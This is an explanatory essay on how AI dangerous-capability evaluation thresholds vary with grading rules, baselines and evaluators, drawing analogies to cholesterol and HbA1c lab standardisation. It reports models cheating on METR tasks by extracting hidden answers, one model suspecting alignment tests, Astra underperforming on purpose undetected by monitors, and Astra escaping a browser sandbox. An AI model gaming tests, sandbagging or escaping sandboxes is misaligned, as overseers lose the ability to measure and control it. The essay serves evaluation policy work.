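Scores on Irregular's three sets of tests depended strongly on the choice of tasks. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges, averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, and solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once. All three sets measure hacking ability, but a cutpoint chosen for one would make no sense for another. The tests resemble the HbA1c methods of 1997, which measured different substances under similar names.

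Even a test with the same name changes over time. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data might have included the flaws used in ExploitBench, or solutions to them, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Evaluators also replace tasks that have become too easy. METR found that most of the tasks behind its original measure took human contractors eight hours or less, and concluded that it needed much longer tasks.

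The Astra system card includes a general warning about such changes in its section on how safely models respond to difficult requests. OpenAI advises against comparing the scores directly with those in earlier cards because it has since changed its policies, graders and datasets. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had configured the test wrongly. That error was more like the faulty calibrator behind the English HbA1c retests than a difference of method, and OpenAI could fix it once somebody noticed.

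### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. Sol often cheated. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count these attempts. Two of the results below come from METR (2026) and the middle one from a report in R&D World:

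| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but changing the grading rule multiplies the result by more than 20 and moves it far outside the first row's interval. The grading rule therefore matters more here than random error does. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of its instructions affects how often models cheat, so a different evaluator might have had fewer cheating attempts to classify.

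It is unclear which rule suits a dangerous-capability threshold. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but if it cheats by finding and extracting a hidden answer, it has shown some skill at getting around restrictions, which would be relevant to a cybersecurity threshold.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. Counting those nine as successes gives a score of 90%, so the scoring method would determine whether Astra passed a cutpoint of 60%. The 90% score is more relevant if an attacker can try again as often as necessary, and the average is more relevant if the first failure would alert the defenders.

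### Compared with which humans?

A model's time horizon depends partly on the people who were timed on the tasks. If an evaluator had timed people who took twice as long on every task, the same model results would have given a time horizon twice as long. ARC-AGI-3 also relies on a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra, at maximum effort and with OpenAI's features, needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels. It would probably have looked less impressive against a baseline of experienced puzzle-solvers.

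Some thresholds stated in words also include a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model appears to add less when the baseline year is later, because people already had more help.

Whether AI has reached Anthropic's research threshold, a doubling of the rate of progress, can depend on the evaluator's estimate of the normal rate. Suppose that AI improves 50-fold in a year. An evaluator who thinks ninefold is normal would require at least 81-fold (9 × 9) and conclude that the threshold has not been reached. An evaluator who thinks sixfold is normal would require only 36-fold (6 × 6) and conclude that it has.

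### Bias and imprecision in AI scores

Most of these causes act like bias, because they shift the result by roughly the same amount each time an evaluator repeats the test. Examples are limiting a model to 2.5 million tokens, counting cheating as failure, eliciting capabilities weakly, and using a particular version of the tasks or a particular human baseline.

Imprecision comes mainly from the model itself, which can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The Decoder reports that in AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten. If Mythos Preview's true success rate is 30%, ten new attempts would produce one to six successes about 96% of the time. The difference between the two models is therefore much too small to show which is better at the attack.

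According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or longer, so success or failure on one or two of them can change a high time horizon considerably. These effects would average out if the evaluator kept drawing new tasks, but if it uses the same five for every model, any peculiarity of those tasks becomes part of its bias. A consistently strict grader also adds bias by lowering every score, while one who judges similar answers differently adds scatter.

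A laboratory can often summarise a cholesterol machine's bias as a percentage or a straight line, but the bias of an AI evaluation is harder to describe. In Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, the effect of the setup depended on how much reasoning the model did, and AISI found that the effect of a larger budget depends on the model's age.

### A hypothetical threshold of 60%

The following example is hypothetical. Suppose that developers agree on a hacking test and treat a score of 60% or more as the point at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Two evaluators use the same tasks, but Evaluator A gives the model better tools and more time, so its scores are always ten points higher than Evaluator B's. Each measures the same six models:

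| Model | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Stronger safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 42% | By neither score |
| 2 | 58% | 48% | By neither score |
| 3 | 61% | 51% | Only by A's score |
| 4 | 64% | 54% | Only by A's score |
| 5 | 69% | 59% | Only by A's score |
| 6 | 73% | 63% | By both scores |

The evaluators disagree about half of the models, even though their scores are perfectly correlated. B's low scores have the same effect as raising the cutpoint to 70% on A's scale, just as a biased cholesterol machine effectively shifts the diagnostic cutpoint.

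Suppose also that the safeguards are those OpenAI requires at its High level for cybersecurity. If the developer of Model 4 uses A's score, it must protect the model against theft and misuse before release, and it must add safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company. If it uses B's score, it can release the model without any of these safeguards. A developer free to choose its evaluator would have a financial reason to choose B.

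Repeating the test only makes the evaluators more certain of opposite conclusions, just as repeating an HbA1c test on a biased machine does not remove the bias. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the model attempts each one once, with independent attempts. Model 4 then has about an 83% chance of reaching 60% with Evaluator A and about a 13% chance with Evaluator B. With ten attempts at each task, the chance rises to more than 99% with A and falls almost to zero with B.

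The constant ten-point gap makes this example simpler than the real cases. If B's setup lowered Model 6's score by 15 points but Model 5's by only five, Model 6 would score 58% and Model 5 would score 64%. B would then require safeguards for Model 5 but not for Model 6, even though Model 6 is more capable by A's measure.

A committee that used holistic judgement might ask for a deeper investigation of a model that scored 59%, just below the 60% line, and experts might then find the abilities that B's test had missed. It would have less reason to look further at Model 3, which scored 51% with B. Under OpenAI's procedure, the Safety Advisory Group could stop at that point.

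How often a new model falls into the ten-point band where the evaluators disagree depends on how quickly models improve. Irregular's average for CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for Astra, a gain of 32 points, and ARC Prize lists its results for these two generations about eight weeks apart. If each new model gained 32 points and the starting point relative to the threshold were random, a series of models would have about a 31% chance (10/32) of including one in the band. With the smaller gain on FrontierCyber, 23 points, the chance would be about 43%. The next model would then score above the threshold with both evaluators, perhaps only weeks later, but the developer could already have released the earlier model without the safeguards.

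## Which medical remedies could work for AI thresholds, and where does the comparison fail?

In the hypothetical example, Evaluator B's scores were always ten points below Evaluator A's. A cholesterol laboratory with a steady error like that would compare its results on some samples with a reference laboratory's and adjust its machine. AI evaluators have no agreed reference score to adjust to. Six of medicine's remedies have possible AI versions, and by late 2026 evaluators had tried parts of several.

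### A reference protocol

A reference method for AI would be a written procedure that fixes the tasks, tools, token budget, number of attempts, grader and rules for handling cheating. Its result would be the model's score by definition, just as an Abell-Kendall result is by definition a sample's cholesterol level.

The closest existing document is NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the first joint guidance from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators should always use the same grading criteria and graders when they compare results. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record and justify these choices, but it does not prescribe a budget or a set of tools. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results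 or how to test AI agents, which use tools over many steps, as in a long hacking task. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It advises evaluators to keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same when comparing models, but to use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build when finding out what one model can do. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, which would give the evaluators one result in common.

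A protocol would also have to specify which grader to use. *FUSE* (2026) compared automated graders on 360 model responses and found that they agreed only moderately on how harmful the responses were, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.58. Standards bodies are reluctant to be this specific. NIST, the US standards institute, planned a testing standard without specific prescriptions because methods were changing quickly.

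A hospital that knows its machine's bias can correct for it, but AI evaluators probably can't do the same. No single correction would convert Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores from one setup to the other, so evaluators would have to run the reference protocol itself.

### Several evaluators, one model

A developer would split a sample by freezing one version of a model and giving several evaluators the same access to it. The international network published three joint exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later one. It reports that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise, and that a few others, such as Australia's, ran tests of their own. Canada and Kenya translated tasks, annotated answers and wrote analyses, but there is no record of either running the models. Much of the work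 was therefore like several doctors reading one laboratory's results.

The third exercise does offer useful evidence about setups. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes gave two unnamed models two sets of hacking tasks and varied the prompts, token budget, tools and randomness of the output. Most of these settings made little difference. The choice of tasks mattered most. One model solved 67.5% of one set and 10.5% of the other, while two alternative prompts lowered the first figure only to about 62%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped. These results may already be out of date, because AISI has found that newer models make better use of large budgets.

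A frozen blood sample stays much the same wherever it is sent, but NAAIMES warns that the same model may have different abilities depending on which company hosts it. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check early results against published scores, including the developer's, and to investigate large discrepancies. This would catch faults, but it could also tempt evaluators to keep adjusting until their scores match the developer's. To prevent this, evaluators could submit their scores before seeing anyone else's, as laboratories do when they apply for CDC's certificate.

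NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden questions make it less likely that a model has learned the answers in advance, but they can show how much evaluators disagree only if several evaluators use them.

### Agreement at the threshold

CDC checks a laboratory's bias at exactly 200 and 240 mg/dL. The AI equivalent would be to test models close to a threshold and count how often evaluators reach the same decision.

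The part of the July 2025 exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information used a measure of this kind for single tasks. This measure, the *discrepancy rate*, is the share of tasks on which an AI grader and a human disagree about whether the model passed. Suppose a grader wrongly passes ten tasks out of 100 and wrongly fails ten others. The overall pass rate is right, but the discrepancy rate is 20%. Opposite errors also cancelled across 37 groups of cholesterol instruments, whose average bias was near zero. The exercise did not test whether evaluators would agree that a whole model had crossed a threshold.

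A grader's bias can also affect one company's models more than another's. In *FUSE*, the grader GPT-4o-mini scored the harm in responses from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of the other graders. For other companies' models, the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points. Near a threshold, a grader like this could put a GPT model in a higher category than an equally harmful model from another company.

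Laboratories can easily find patients with cholesterol near 240 mg/dL, but few AI models are near any given threshold. Evaluators might create some by limiting a model's reasoning or by saving versions of it during training. An artificially weakened model might not behave like a naturally weaker one, just as freeze-dried serum does not always behave like fresh blood. A more basic obstacle is that OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish numerical thresholds at which evaluators could check whether their results agree.

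### An error limit and a zone for more tests

The formula for total error in cholesterol testing also works for AI scores. Take the hypothetical hacking test with 100 tasks and a threshold of 60%. If a model attempts each task once and its attempts are independent, the standard deviation of its score at the threshold is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points

With an allowed bias of 3 points, the total error limit is 3 + (1.96 × 4.9), or about 12.6 points. Any score from about 47% to 73% would require more testing. Ten attempts at each task would reduce the limit to about 6 points and narrow this range to 54–66%. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in success rates stopped falling after about five attempts.

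NAAIMES recommends reporting a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, with every result. An interval based on one evaluator's repeated attempts reflects random scatter but not that evaluator's bias. Evaluator A's and evaluator B's scores differ by 10 points, so they could not both be within 3 points of a reference score, however narrow their intervals.

Some developers and institutes already use tests in stages, as Google DeepMind does with its Tracked levels. UK AISI reports that France's evaluation institute recommends light tests first, then deeper ones if the light tests show a signal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, and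 a score of 60% or more leads to further testing.

In this scheme, as in OpenAI's, a falsely low score can end the inquiry. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so the range of scores that triggers more testing should extend further below the threshold than above it.

### A second evaluator with a different setup

A doctor can check a suspicious HbA1c result by sending another sample to a laboratory that uses a different manufacturer's method. AI developers already use outside evaluators in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that one purpose of outside assessments is to confirm safety-related evaluations. OpenAI reports that METR and Apollo Research have used its models' reasoning records in their evaluations since GPT-5.

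The medical rule may need reversing, however. Requiring two abnormal results protects healthy people from a false diagnosis of diabetes. Suppose that each of two AI evaluators misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent:

| When safeguards are required | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's score is high | 20% | 10% |
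| Both scores are high | 36% | 1% |
| Either score is high | 4% | 19% |

If a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary safeguard, the third rule is best. The second evaluator would then be most useful for checking models that the first one has cleared.

The evaluators' errors also need to be independent, which conflicts with making their results comparable. NAAIMES recommends common software such as Inspect, and OpenAI wants evaluators to include Codex. Two evaluators with the same tools could miss the same problems, just as two laboratories with the same miscalibrated machine could make the same errors. Both evaluators may also depend on the developer. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access.

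### When the test changes

The HbA1c cutpoint of 6.5% applies only on the NGSP scale. Anyone setting an AI threshold would similarly need to name the version of the test they used.

McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a change that would matter. OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures, into one with open-ended questions, which it considered harder and more realistic. Suppose that the original questions had four options and that a model guessed whenever it did not know the answer. A score of 60% would mean that it knew

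(0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 47%

of the answers. On the open-ended version, the same knowledge would earn 47%, so a developer that kept the threshold at 60% would be raising it without saying so. Real conversions are less tidy, because performance on the two formats may correlate poorly. Evaluators would have to run the same models on both versions.

METR did something close to this when it added tasks to its time-horizon test and changed the software. It reported the change and retested models. NAAIMES recommends version numbers that distinguish a major redesign from a small correction. Retesting requires continued access to older models, and a conversion based on them may not hold for newer models that make better use of tools and long budgets.

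### What developers and auditors report

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each one that applies. Among other things, the report should state which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were active, how they elicited its performance and graded its answers, and how people did on the same test. It should also give the scores that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and state whether the developer chose them before the test. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen it.

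This makes descriptions of tests comparable, but not the scores. If Evaluators A and B both met every criterion, a reader could see that A had allowed more time and better tools, but would still not know which score to compare with 60%. STREAM also does not rate the quality of a test, so a poor test can earn full marks if the report describes it fully. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, not hacking tests.

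Other projects address the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that combines information on 101,843 results from 5,816 models and signals whether scores are comparable. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that outside assessors can use to check whether a company meets a standard.

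Outside auditors are about to become more common. On 3 December 2026, the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed its September accord on AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

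According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limitations and main findings, and auditors to disclose their commercial relationships. Desai's firm sells such audits and might gain from stricter rules, but the gap matters for thresholds too, because an auditor could confirm that a company's controls work without measuring its model's abilities.

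OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose the claim they are testing, the model's tools and safeguards, the budget, the elicitation methods, and any checks for cheating, refusals and awareness of the test. These disclosures would explain many differences between scores, but they would not require evaluators to use the same budget.

### Can a capability have a correct value?

A blood sample contains a definite amount of cholesterol, however well it is measured, but hacking ability has no comparable quantity. Astra's scores differed widely between Irregular's test sets, and a better test could not show which score was its "true" ability. Evaluators might agree perfectly on a score that reflects little of what attackers could do with the model.

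Neither the Abell-Kendall scale for cholesterol nor the NGSP scale for HbA1c gives the exact chemical amount, but doctors could use both because laboratories followed a common procedure. An agreed protocol for testing AI could likewise give consistent decisions without measuring capability exactly. But doctors also knew how results on the medical scales related to disease, and an AI protocol would need evidence that its scores predict real misuse.

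### Why the average evaluator is the wrong target

Laboratories' errors fall on both sides of the true value, so the average result from many good laboratories is usually close to it. AI evaluators more often underestimate what a model can do. Suppose three evaluators report scores of 48%, 55% and 63% for the same model. The average is about 55%, but if the third result is sound, the model can reach 63%. The lower scores show only that the other two evaluators' setups did not elicit that performance.

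OpenAI therefore advises evaluators to describe a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the token budget. In one AISI test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no levelling off.

Another option is to use the highest score, but that score may come from cheating. METR's initial results for GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of about 13 hours, but this fell to about six when METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the tasks. The highest score may also come from luck. If a model's true success rate is 55% with all three setups and each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, each evaluator has an 11% chance of reporting 60% or more, and there is a 28% chance that at least one of the three will.

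Repeating the top evaluator's test with fresh attempts would reduce that false alarm rate to about 3%. If the evaluator's tools drew out more of the model's ability, the second score would usually be high too. Repetition can therefore distinguish better elicitation from luck, although it cannot remove a laboratory's bias.

Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to allow, because a model may succeed at almost anything after enough attempts. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of one success. If each attempt costs $200 and 5% succeed, one success costs about $4,000 on average. An evaluator can compare that figure with an attacker's likely resources.

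### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a blood sample, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in a scenario where high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, versus none in the comparison condition.

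Agreement between evaluators offers little protection against a model that hides an ability, since it may hide it from all of them. Evaluators can look for this directly, as Apollo did, by giving a model a reason to fail and reading its reasoning. This is the best available answer, but it is incomplete. NAAIMES cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it. The problem affects expert judgement as well as numerical thresholds, because experts rely on many of the same tests.

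### Tests that wear out

The Abell-Kendall method has served as a reference for cholesterol for decades, but hacking tests can lose their value in months, as ExploitBench did when Astra scored 100% on it. A test protocol that took a year to negotiate might be too easy by the time evaluators adopted it.

Saturation harms rankings more than thresholds. If three models all score 100%, the test cannot rank them, but it still shows that all three have passed 60%. An easy test can also rule out a capability, because a model that fails it is probably weak. Saturation becomes a problem at the next level of danger, where evaluators need harder tasks and a new threshold for them.

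### Where should the line go?

Missing a dangerous capability could cost far more than adding unnecessary safeguards. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, and the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are justified once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Requiring a probability above 50% would set the threshold much too high.

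This is a reason to lower a numerical threshold, not to abandon it. Saudek's panel likewise proposed a lower HbA1c value for further testing than for diagnosis. For AI, however, the relative harm of misses and false alarms is very uncertain. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the critical probability is about 9%, and if it is 10,000 times as harmful, 0.01%. False alarms also do harm, for example by delaying releases or requiring expensive monitoring.

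Developers also lack data comparable to DETECT-2's on HbA1c and eye damage. They cannot wait for such data, because it would come from the disasters the thresholds are meant to prevent.

Human uplift studies could partly substitute. These compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI model, often in a randomised trial. If novices began to succeed at a safe stand-in for a dangerous task when they used models above a certain score, that score would be a reasonable threshold. Until studies show such a result, any threshold would be partly arbitrary. The American glucose cutpoints of 1979 were arbitrary too, as the group that set them acknowledged, but they gave doctors a common rule. A common AI threshold could at least prevent two developers from treating equally capable models differently.

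### Would expert judgement be safer?

OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision to judgement, and there are good reasons for this. A score covers only the tasks that somebody thought to include. Experts can weigh evidence that cannot be expressed as a percentage, such as Astra's escape from a browser's sandbox, and can respond to a new danger before anyone has built a test for it.

A published number also gives developers a target to stay below. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. An AI developer could get a similar result without breaking any rules if it were allowed to choose a small token budget or a lenient evaluator.

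But the same commercial pressure can influence judgement, in ways that are harder for outsiders to detect. McCaslin and colleagues note that teams often conduct and review dangerous-capability tests under intense time pressure. They want developers to decide, before running a test, how they will interpret its scores, because this promotes impartiality. Judgement can also be inconsistent, as it was among the New Hampshire doctors who chose their own thresholds for high cholesterol.

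The safest arrangement is probably a numerical threshold that experts can override to add safeguards but not to remove them. A score above the threshold would trigger safeguards automatically, and experts could also require them for a model that scored below it. To remove safeguards from a model above the threshold, a developer would have to show that the score was wrong, for example because the model had cheated, and an outside evaluator would have to confirm the error.
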